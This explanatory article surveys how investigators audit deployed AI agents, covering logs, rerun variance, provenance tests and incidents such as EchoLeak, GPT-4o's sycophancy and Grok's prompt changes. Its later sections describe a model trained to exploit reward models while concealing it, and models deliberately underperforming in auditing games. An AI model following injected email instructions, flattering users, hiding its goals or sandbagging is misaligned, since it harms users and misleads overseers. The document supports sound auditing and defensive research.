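# Auditing deployed AI systems through their interaction histories

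## How an AI system's past affects what it does now

A retrospective audit of an AI system tries to work out what the system did and why from whatever records survive, as accident investigators do for aircraft. Such audits became more necessary once companies began connecting language models to tools, so that software which had only written text could also send email, change files and pay out money. When such a system does something harmful or baffling, much of the explanation lies in its past: who trained and configured it, what people told it, what it had stored, and which other AI systems it had dealt with.

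Testing before release and live monitoring have similar aims but use different evidence. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built *CatchBench*, a benchmark for auditors of AI agents, around this difference. Before a run, an auditor has only the configuration, and can check whether the agent has more permissions than its job needs. During a run, the auditor sees a growing part of the record without knowing the ending, and has to flag a failure early without raising too many false alarms. After a run, the auditor has the whole record and can ask whether the run failed, at which step, and from what kind of fault. This auditor has the most evidence but can no longer stop anything and, as Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents*, cannot add details that nobody captured at the time. It can also be hard to tell why an audit found nothing because, as Zhao and colleagues note,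 a thin record and a weak method produce the same bad score.

### The parts of a deployed system

In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers and pay refunds. Shop policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, once the goods are back in the warehouse. On 12 June, the agent refunds a customer £180 for headphones that arrived 70 days earlier and that the customer still has. On 3 June, the shop had switched to a different contractor to run the agent.

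The central part of the system is the model, a trained network. Its weights are numbers set by training, and they change only when someone trains the model again, so answering customers does not alter them. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model writes a tool call (a structured request to run a program, query a service or change a file), the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes its next output.

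The operator is whoever configures and runs the system at a given time, here the second contractor. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the developer's statement of how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes operators, who build on Anthropic's programming interface (API), from the end users who interact with what they build. Operators usually write the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The system prompt is part of the context window, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. Persistent memory is stored outside that window, in files or databases that carry information from one session to the next, and a note in memory has no effect on the model until a program or tool call copies it into the window. The warehouse in the example has its own agent, run by a logistics firm, which sends the shop's agent messages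 about returned parcels. Agents that exchange messages, delegate tasks or change a shared environment make up a multi-agent system.

People tend to call the whole system "the model", which can lead investigators to look in the wrong place. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March, it shipped a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. The bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the context on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had started. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of the model's messages. When engineers removed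 prompt lines one at a time to measure their effects, one evaluation showed a 3% drop from that line. The API, which other firms use to reach the same models, was unaffected.

### How the past reaches the next output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for the probability of a whole output:

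$$P_\theta(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C)$$

$Y$ is the output, a run of $T$ tokens from $y_1$ to $y_T$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights and $C$ for the context. The vertical bar means "given", $y_{<t}$ means the tokens already written in this output, and $\prod$ means that the probabilities of the single tokens multiply together. At each step the software draws the next token at random from the distribution, and likelier tokens come up more often. Mei and colleagues then break the context into its parts:

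$$C = A(c_{\text{instr}},\, c_{\text{know}},\, c_{\text{tools}},\, c_{\text{mem}},\, c_{\text{state}},\, c_{\text{query}})$$

These are the instructions, knowledge looked up from outside sources, descriptions of the available tools, persistent memory, the current state (of the user, the world or other agents), and the user's request. The assembly step, $A$, is the software that formats and joins these pieces.

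Two AI systems with the same weights and the same context have the same odds of producing any given output, however different their pasts. An earlier event can therefore affect a later decision, such as whether to grant a refund, only if something carried its effects forward. Training may have changed the weights, or a person or program may have stored text that later came back into the context. A tool may have changed, or something in the outside world that a tool later reads, such as a date entered wrongly in the order database. If a supervisor told the agent in a chat in March never to refund opened headphones, and nothing saved that chat or anything derived from it, the instruction has no influence in June.

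This formula is slightly too simple. Settings sent with the request, such as reasoning effort, also shape the output, and an investigator should count them as configuration. The formula also covers only what the model writes, not its effects. For example, the same request from the model to pay £180 fails if the refund tool has a £50 limit and succeeds if the limit is £250.

The larger problem in practice is that investigators rarely have $C$. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes an agent's context as something the system repeatedly assembles, modifies and compresses as it works. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the files that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on a computer. They found that the program does not store the context window it assembled for the model, so an examiner has to rebuild it from its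 parts, some of which may have changed since.

### Three histories

The past of a deployed system divides fairly naturally into three histories, partly because different people hold the records.

One part of an AI system's past is its history of ownership and configuration, which covers who has held the model, who has run the system, and what each of them set. This history leaves traces in old versions of the system prompt, settings files and their backups, tool permissions and contracts. It can also leave traces in the weights, if an earlier holder trained the model further. Anthropic's present understanding is that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model, so if the shop's first contractor had trained the model to sound more accommodating, nobody could assume that only its tone had changed. In the refund case, the investigator compares the system prompts from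 before and after 3 June. The new contractor removed an instruction to check every delivery date against the order database, regardless of what was in the agent's notes, and raised the refund tool's limit from £50 to £250.

A system's input history is what people, documents and tools fed into it. It is recorded in transcripts (the stored sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results from a run), memory files and uploaded documents. In the transcript for 12 June, the customer writes that the delivery was "a couple of weeks ago". The transcript also shows the software loading a memory note from February, with an instruction to accept the customer's delivery date because the warehouse move had made the dates in the order system wrong. The agent had written the note on a supervisor's instruction. It was correct in February, but nobody deleted it when the move was over.

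The third history consists of the system's interactions with other AI systems. It can survive in message logs at either end, records of delegated tasks, shared files, and memory notes that one agent wrote after hearing from another. Here the shop's transcript has a message from the warehouse agent confirming that the headphones had come back. The logistics firm's log shows that the parcel belonged to a different order, with two digits of the order number swapped. Without that log, an investigator would know that the message was false but not why.

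Messages between agents are easy to misread. Gruber and Hilgert found that when OpenClaw's main agent hands work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the instruction with the role "user", as if a person had typed it. Nian and colleagues describe a related gap in which Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, B calls an outside service through a third-party add-on, and the log records B's call but not that A started it.

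Something like the refund case has happened on a small scale. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's office run by a Claude agent. The company later added a second agent as "CEO" to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Someone who read only the customers' messages would have missed the two agents' messages to each other. But Anthropic was also upgrading the model, rewriting the instructions and adding tools around that time, and the phases weren't clearly separated, so the before-and-after figures don't isolate the CEO agent's effect.

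### What happened, why, and who is responsible

Together, the three histories show quite well what happened to the refund. The investigator knows the tool call, the amount, the time, and most of what the context contained. Gruber and Hilgert separate this kind of factual record from its explanation, and treat linking actions to causes and people as a later, interpretive step.

Explaining why the agent paid means asking whether it would still have sent the money without the February note, without the warehouse message, or under the old prompt. Perhaps the payment required the note, the message and the new prompt together, or perhaps any two would have been enough. The transcript may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, and that text may well mention the note. That would be a lead worth following, but chain of thought can be incomplete and may not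 reflect the real cause.

Identifying what caused an action does not settle who is responsible for it. The note might turn out to have had the largest effect, although the supervisor who asked for it did nothing wrong. The contractor who removed a safeguard might bear more of the blame for a smaller effect, and how much depends on what the contract required. Nian and colleagues, whose paper also sets formal conditions for the record, want an audit to establish what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They do not list why it happened, and for some purposes an auditor can do without knowing. For example, the refund broke the 30-day rule regardless of why the agent paid it.

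### Why one rerun proves little

An auditor can test whether the February note influenced the payment by deleting the note, running the agent again and seeing whether it still pays. One rerun is weak evidence, because the model's output varies randomly between runs.

Engineers can reduce the randomness in a model's output by lowering a setting called the temperature. At temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token, which makes the output deterministic, at least in theory, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025). In practice the output often still varies. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8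 as "New York City". The answers varied because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which affects how the results are rounded. After rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers, but the model ran more slowly. Investigators who access a model through someone else's server usually can't make this change.

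Small differences between an agent's runs grow because each output and tool result becomes part of the context for the next step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs with identical set-ups often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent solved 52.9% of its tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so on about 37% of tasks the same starting point led to both success and failure. These agents kept their whole conversation in the context. Many deployed agents summarise theirs as they go, and the study does not show how much randomness that adds. Results also vary between runs in office work. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about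 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts was noise between runs rather than an effect of how the agent was configured.

When Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same actions in OpenClaw, the settings files, credential stores and folder layouts were the same each time. But a request for a reminder could produce either a scheduled job or an edit to a file of periodic tasks. Replies from outside services, which an investigator cannot control, also varied. Gruber and Hilgert conclude that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation for what the agent did.

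A fault may be real even if engineers cannot reproduce it. Anthropic's engineers could not at first reproduce the Claude Code problems in their own use or in their evaluations, and they found it hard to tell the early complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to detect. The engineers took over a week to confirm the cause.

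A single rerun gives only weak evidence that the note caused the wrong refund. Suppose, for illustration, that with everything as it stood on 12 June, the agent pays wrongly in 30% of runs. The investigator deletes the note and reruns once, and the agent pays no refund. That result would occur 70% of the time if the note made no difference, and 90% of the time if deleting it cut the error rate to 10%. It therefore favours the note as a cause by only 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. Ten independent reruns, all without a refund, would favour it by about 12 to 1, which is why serious attempts to estimate causes by replay repeat the comparison many times.

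## Up to 2025: proposals for agent records and developers' first public explanations

The idea of storing a record for later investigators came to AI from aviation. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant parts of the machine's internal state. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, describes an audit that a company's own staff carry out while a system is in development. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The documents go into an audit report so that someone can later check what the developers knew and decided.

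Outsiders investigating a real failure usually had neither a recording nor an audit report. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, therefore worked from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They could nearly always tell what a system was for, and often what methods it used, but they had to rely on expert judgement for the technical cause, so they labelled causes as potential or likely.

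### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An AI agent's actions usually run through several companies' computers, so a recorder on one machine would miss much of what the agent does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examined three measures that could show who is using agents, where, how and why: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output, such as a watermark in an image or a header on a request to another company's service. It may indicate only that some agent is involved, or it may point to a particular agent and to an "agent card" describing the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people behind it. If a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, it can take the identifier from the transactions, look up the card, and ask the firm running the agent to investigate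 or shut it down. This only works if identifiers are hard to remove or forge, and Chan and colleagues concede that hostile users may easily strip watermarks.

Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's activity as it happens and can block it. The software doesn't have to store anything, which suits business customers who don't want a supplier keeping their data, but if it stores nothing, a later investigator has no records to examine. It also catches only problems that can be recognised at the time.

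Activity logs are the measure meant for investigating incidents afterwards. They record an agent's inputs and outputs, and can also cover its reasoning, its use of memory and changes to its weights. Chan and colleagues propose that two kinds of company keep them. The deployer, which runs the agent and offers it to users, can see all the inputs and outputs, so its log better shows how a tool's answer affected the agent. The provider of a tool or service, such as a bank or a booking site, sees only the requests that reach it, but knows more about what those requests did. In the online shop's refund case, the contractor's log would contain the February note and the warehouse message, and the payment company's log would show whether the £180 had gone out.

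Investigators may have to combine several of these logs. If a user retires one agent and starts another with the same inputs and memory, an investigator needs the old agent's log to explain what the new one does. An agent can also start subagents, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for detecting this. Some behaviour looks harmless in any single log. For example, one agent raising a price means little, but a group of agents raising prices in step might be colluding. To combine the logs, an investigator has to establish which entries in different companies' logs concern the same agent, and a unique identifier would make that much easier.

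Chan and colleagues did not build or test these measures, or recommend introducing them immediately. Their main worry was privacy. If agents come to do people's shopping, banking and correspondence, a full log of an agent's activity will be nearly a full log of its user's. They suggested collecting more detail only where the risk is higher, and giving each investigator only the access they need. Logging by deployers would also miss people who run downloaded models on their own hardware. Cloud companies could ask large customers for proof of logging, and service providers could refuse agents without identifiers, but an agent that uses a website the way a person does might still get through. When the company under investigation keeps the log itself, outsiders also need some assurance that nobody has edited it, which tamper-evident logs are meant to provide.

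### Sorting causes by the evidence for them

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, asked how an investigator should use such records. They adapted a method from aviation, where investigators trace a crash from the organisation's practices, through supervision and working conditions, to the pilot's error. Their version for agents sorts causes into three kinds.

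System factors stay the same across uses of the agent. They include training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's inputs and carries out its tool calls. Contextual factors are specific to one use. They are the task as the user set it, the tools, and the information the agent found or lacked. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. For example, an agent adding payments to a web application might overlook existing code, fail to understand that a subscription charges people repeatedly, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind. They treat these errors as the most direct cause of the harm, with system and contextual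 factors as underlying causes.

In the refund case, the missing instruction to check delivery dates would be a system factor, and the false message from the warehouse would be a contextual one. The cognitive error would be the agent's failure to recognize that a note about the February move no longer applied. The categories can overlap. A badly specified reward in training, for example, is part of the system but also defines the task, and Ezell and colleagues advise filing it under whichever category helps someone find a fix.

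They then match each kind of record to the causes it can help to identify:

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, change logs | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts, web pages and other outside information, tool versions, states and errors | No | Yes | No |
| Model's reasoning, its outputs and actions, timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
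| Exact configuration and access to the model, mainly for reruns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table is useful for working out what an investigator can't learn when a record is missing. Without change logs, for instance, an investigator will struggle to tell whether a recent update introduced the fault. But the division is too strict in places, since nobody can tell whether an agent misunderstood a request without reading it.

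Ezell and colleagues want the incident report to contain details a company can share fairly safely, such as the exact model and system version, the temperature, a description of the tools and a redacted log. The company should keep the rest for investigators who ask, including complete inputs and outputs for the model and each piece of software around it, and a log of training and scaffolding changes for every version. For each tool, it should record what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after. The earlier state is easy to overlook. For example, screenshots from a browsing agent may not show that someone agreed to a data-collection policy in a previous session. How long the company keeps these records depends partly on its legal duties, and Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that the company extends when an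 investigation requires it.

Their worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Researchers at Aim Labs, a security group, found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions placed in text it reads while working. Microsoft fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

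The contextual factor is clear enough, because an attacker could put text into an inbox that Copilot read. On the system side, the scaffolding neither filtered out the instructions nor stopped the confidential output. Its design is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft had no such checks or had checks that failed. The cognitive error is harder to identify. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. Both explanations fit the public evidence, since the email and the leaked data would be the same in either case, but they might require different fixes. Marking the source of each piece of text more clearly might help if Copilot confused the sources, but if it recognised the attack, Microsoft would probably have to change how the model responds to such text.

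To decide between them, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning, and the change logs for Microsoft's defences. Even the model's reasoning might not settle the question, since it may not reflect the real cause. Public databases have the same difficulty and less evidence. Using Pittaras and McGregor's method, the AI Incident Database attributed a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". With the developer's records, an investigator could have checked for a more specific cause, such as instructions that biased human raters' feedback.

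### OpenAI's account of a flattering model

Developers hold records of their own systems, and in 2025 several explained failures in public. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published almost immediately afterwards, attributed the behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2025) was much happier with this account and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

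OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning the company scores the model's answers with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

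The rollback is fairly good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, since the earlier version was more balanced. But it can't show which change was responsible, or whether several were. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different change each time. That takes far more computing power than rerunning a finished model, and OpenAI doesn't report such a test in either post. It rightly hedged, writing that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI had also seen memory (stored information about users) make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

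### Grok and prompt ablation

When the suspected cause is text in the prompt, engineers can test it without any training. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, had two failures of this kind in 2025. In May, Grok's account on the social network X began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement in full. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt early on 14 May, by someone who had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI gave no technical detail of the change. When users asked Grok about it, its replies blamed a "rogue employee". Those replies are poor evidence, because a model has no record of who edited its prompt, and they may have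 been embellished versions of xAI's statement.

xAI was more forthcoming in July. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases unprompted, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. xAI traced the behaviour to an update to code upstream of the bot, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, that had added a set of outdated instructions to the prompt. The web page *groks instructies*, which reposts the company's thread, lists eleven of them. Several are innocuous, such as an instruction to reply in the same language as the post. To find the harmful ones, xAI's engineers used prompt ablation.

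Prompt ablation means removing or restoring instructions one at a time to see which of them produce the behaviour. An engineer chooses a set of test posts, runs each of them many times with the full prompt, and counts the bad replies. The engineer then deletes one line and repeats the whole exercise. If $r(S)$ is the share of bad replies when the prompt contains the set of lines $S$, the effect of removing line $i$ is

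$$\Delta_i^{\text{remove}} = r(S) - r(S \setminus \{i\})$$

where $S \setminus \{i\}$ means all the lines except $i$. Restoring works the other way. The engineer starts from a clean prompt $B$, without any of the suspect lines, and adds one of them:

$$\Delta_i^{\text{restore}} = r(B \cup \{i\}) - r(B)$$

The two tests can disagree when lines interact. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two suspect lines and that the clean prompt gives 1% bad replies:

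| Suspect lines in the prompt | Bad replies if both lines are needed | Bad replies if either line is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% |
| Line 1 only | 1% | 20% |
| Line 2 only | 1% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |

Restoring the lines one at a time has no effect if both are needed, and removing them one at a time has no effect if either is enough, so an engineer who used only one of these tests could wrongly rule out both lines. Testing every combination avoids the problem, but the number of runs grows quickly. Eleven lines have 2,048 combinations, which would take about a million runs at 500 each, compared with 6,000 for the full prompt and eleven single removals. In practice, an engineer would probably start with single removals and then try combinations of the lines that look suspicious.

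xAI blamed three of the eleven lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and go along with hate speech already in the thread. The company deleted the added instructions and then simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the problem had gone.

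This is stronger evidence than a rollback, because the engineers varied individual suspect lines and observed the effect. But xAI's thread doesn't give rates, the number of runs or the combinations tried, so readers can't tell whether each line did harm alone or only with the others. Ablation also doesn't show how a line produces its effect, so the explanation about engagement and core values is xAI's interpretation. An ablation can detect only the effects that its tests measure. Weeks of internal testing had shown nothing wrong with Claude Code's line on message length, and Anthropic found the harm only when it used a broader set of evaluations in the 2026 investigation.

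Outsiders could not easily check xAI's result. Willison noticed that the sentence about offending people did not appear in the history of prompts that xAI had published since May. Anyone relying on that history would have suspected a different line. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* also links the posts about Hitler to an instruction to be politically incorrect. The timing fits xAI's explanation better, since the hidden instructions went live only hours before the company saw the bad replies, but the public line may have contributed, and xAI's thread does not mention testing it.

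Where prompts are public, outsiders can compare whole versions. The Decoder describes how New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different times. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the July prompt. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. These tests show what a whole prompt does, but not which line is responsible. They also leave out any hidden text that a company's own code adds, which xAI blamed in July. Outsiders could not make a similar comparison for the GPT-4o update, because they would have needed OpenAI's training data, reward signals and computing power.

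### Anthropic's faults in the serving software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes problems whose causes prompt ablation would not have found. Users began to complain in August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse, and by the end of the month the complaints were frequent enough for the company to investigate. It found three bugs in the software and hardware that run the models.

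From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long contexts. At first only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, but a routine change on 29 August to how the company distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Users who had been sent to the wrong kind of server tended to be sent there again, so some had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. For Claude on Amazon's cloud service, the share never exceeded 0.18%. Another bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so the answer to a question in English might have Thai characters in the middle.

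The history of the remaining bug began in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token was sometimes dropped from consideration. This happened because different parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently and so identified different tokens as the most likely. The engineers added a workaround, which they removed in late August 2025 after correcting the rounding. They did not realise that the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault was hard to study because its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on.

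Normally the same weights and context give the same odds of each output, but here the odds also depended on which server handled the request. A transcript would show only an ordinary question followed by a strange answer. To explain the answer, an investigator would need to know the kind of server that produced it and the software that server was running. This supports Ezell and colleagues' advice that reruns use the same runtime environment as the original incident.

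Anthropic was more certain about some models than others. It confirmed that the token-selection bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it had user reports compatible with the bug. On 12 September, Anthropic stated in *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, that it had identified an effect on Opus 3, but in its post-mortem five days later it said only that it believed there could have been one. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and removed the faulty code as a precaution.

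Anthropic took longer to diagnose the three bugs than it would have liked. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Internal privacy controls also slowed the work by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. Specific examples from users helped them isolate the problems.

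## 2025: Testing a model for traces of earlier training and earlier owners

The companies that explained their failures in 2025 had trained the models themselves and held most of the records. An investigator has less to work with when a model has changed hands and its records are missing. Suppose the first contractor in the refund case handed over only its model's weights. The system prompts and customer chats would have left no trace in them, because weights change only in training. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) does change the weights, and so does distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. In 2025 several research groups published tests of whether one model descends from another, and ways to recover part of what a model's trainers had taught it.

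### Comparing outputs with a suspected parent

The test that Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena describe in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) requires only the ability to send prompts to the models and read the answers. The investigator has a suspect model $g$ and a candidate parent $f$, and draws a set of $T$ short random prompts. Prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", are useless because almost every model continues them in the same way. For each prompt $x_j$, the investigator records the token that each model thinks most likely to come next, and then calculates how often the two agree:

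$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. No fixed value of $\mu$ proves descent, since unrelated models also agree on many tokens, and heavy fine-tuning reduces a model's agreement with its true parent. The investigator therefore repeats the comparison with control models, which resemble $f$ in purpose and ability but are known not to be ancestors of $g$. If $\mu_i$ is the suspect's rate of agreement with control $i$, the null hypothesis is $\mu \le \mu_i$, meaning that the suspect agrees with the candidate no more often than with that control. A z-test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value for each control. The investigator declares $f$ the parent only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every control, using the Holm-Bonferroni correction to keep the overall risk of a chance rejection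 at 5%. With $m$ controls, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on up to the largest, which must be below 0.05.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 36%. With 300 prompts the p-value is about 0.16, so the test is inconclusive, but with 3,000 it is about 0.0007.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from the public repository Hugging Face, all with at most 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, precision (the share of the test's positive verdicts that were right) was 90–95%, and recall (the share of real parent-child pairs that it found) was 80–90%. On the benchmark of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With so many prompts, even a small difference becomes statistically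 significant, and some small differences have nothing to do with descent. For example, two medical models from different companies may agree unusually often because they learned from similar texts.

The 5% risk therefore covers only bad luck in the choice of prompts, not a bad choice of controls, which can cause many more errors. When Nikolić and colleagues used four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which included specialised models for medicine and coding. Precision also depends on how many of the suspects are descendants. Descendants made up 383 of the 531 models in the larger benchmark, so an investigator who screens mostly unrelated models should expect a larger share of false alarms. The experiments also assumed that the owner was not trying to hide the model's origin. They used downloaded models, whereas a hidden system prompt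 in a finished product could change the answers.

### Comparing weights

An investigator who has the weights of both models can get much stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started training from independent random weights. The method relies on the arbitrary order of the thousands of hidden units in each layer. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output, so if two models started from separate random weights, similar units would be in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't change their positions.

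To use this, the investigator takes the same weight matrix from both models, with one row for each of the $h$ hidden units, and measures the similarity between every row of one matrix and every row of the other. An algorithm then finds the best one-to-one matching, in which unit $i$ of one model corresponds to unit $\pi(i)$ of the other. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation between this matching and the original order:

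$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

If every unit matches the one in the same position, $r$ is 1. For independent models the matching is effectively a random shuffle, so $r$ is usually close to 0. The distribution of $r$ under random shuffling is known, so the investigator can calculate an exact p-value. The investigator repeats this for every layer and combines the p-values with Fisher's method.

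Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. The 69 related pairs all had p-values too small for the computer to represent, while unrelated pairs had ordinary values such as 0.60 and 0.25. The test also linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2 despite 750 billion tokens of further training, and it linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B. A common measure of the difference between two models' output probabilities did much worse. By that measure, CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than two unrelated models were from each other.

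An owner could defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a version that matches the units twice, using two sets of signals that any shuffle should reorder in the same way, and measures whether the two matchings agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but it separated all the related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still detected a link after the researchers replaced single blocks of a model and retrained them from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

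The weight test's null hypothesis counts a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs as independent, so the test misses distillation by design. A positive result also doesn't show whether one model came from the other or both came from a common ancestor. If the shop's model were related to one that the first contractor had published, the contractor might have supplied the shop's model, or both models might derive from the same free download.

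### The search for a planted objective

Knowing a model's ancestry does not reveal what an earlier owner trained it to do. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find that out. Their *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a blind auditing game, in which one group gives a model a hidden objective and others try to identify it. The objective concerned reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, according to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026). One was that they rate recipes more highly if these contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The trainers taught the model to exploit these supposed preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

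Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that investigated found the objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and a team that knows the answer can't play again. Researchers at Anthropic got round this by giving the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, they report that a single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis. When another layer of software pooled the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers had also used the game to develop the agents.

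Success depended mainly on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and on searching the training data. An investigator without the previous owner's records could use only the interpretability tools, and would need the model's weights to do so. Chatting with a model may not be enough. Kocher and colleagues describe a different auditing game, in which auditors had to distinguish two models that deliberately did badly on particular tests from three normal ones. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

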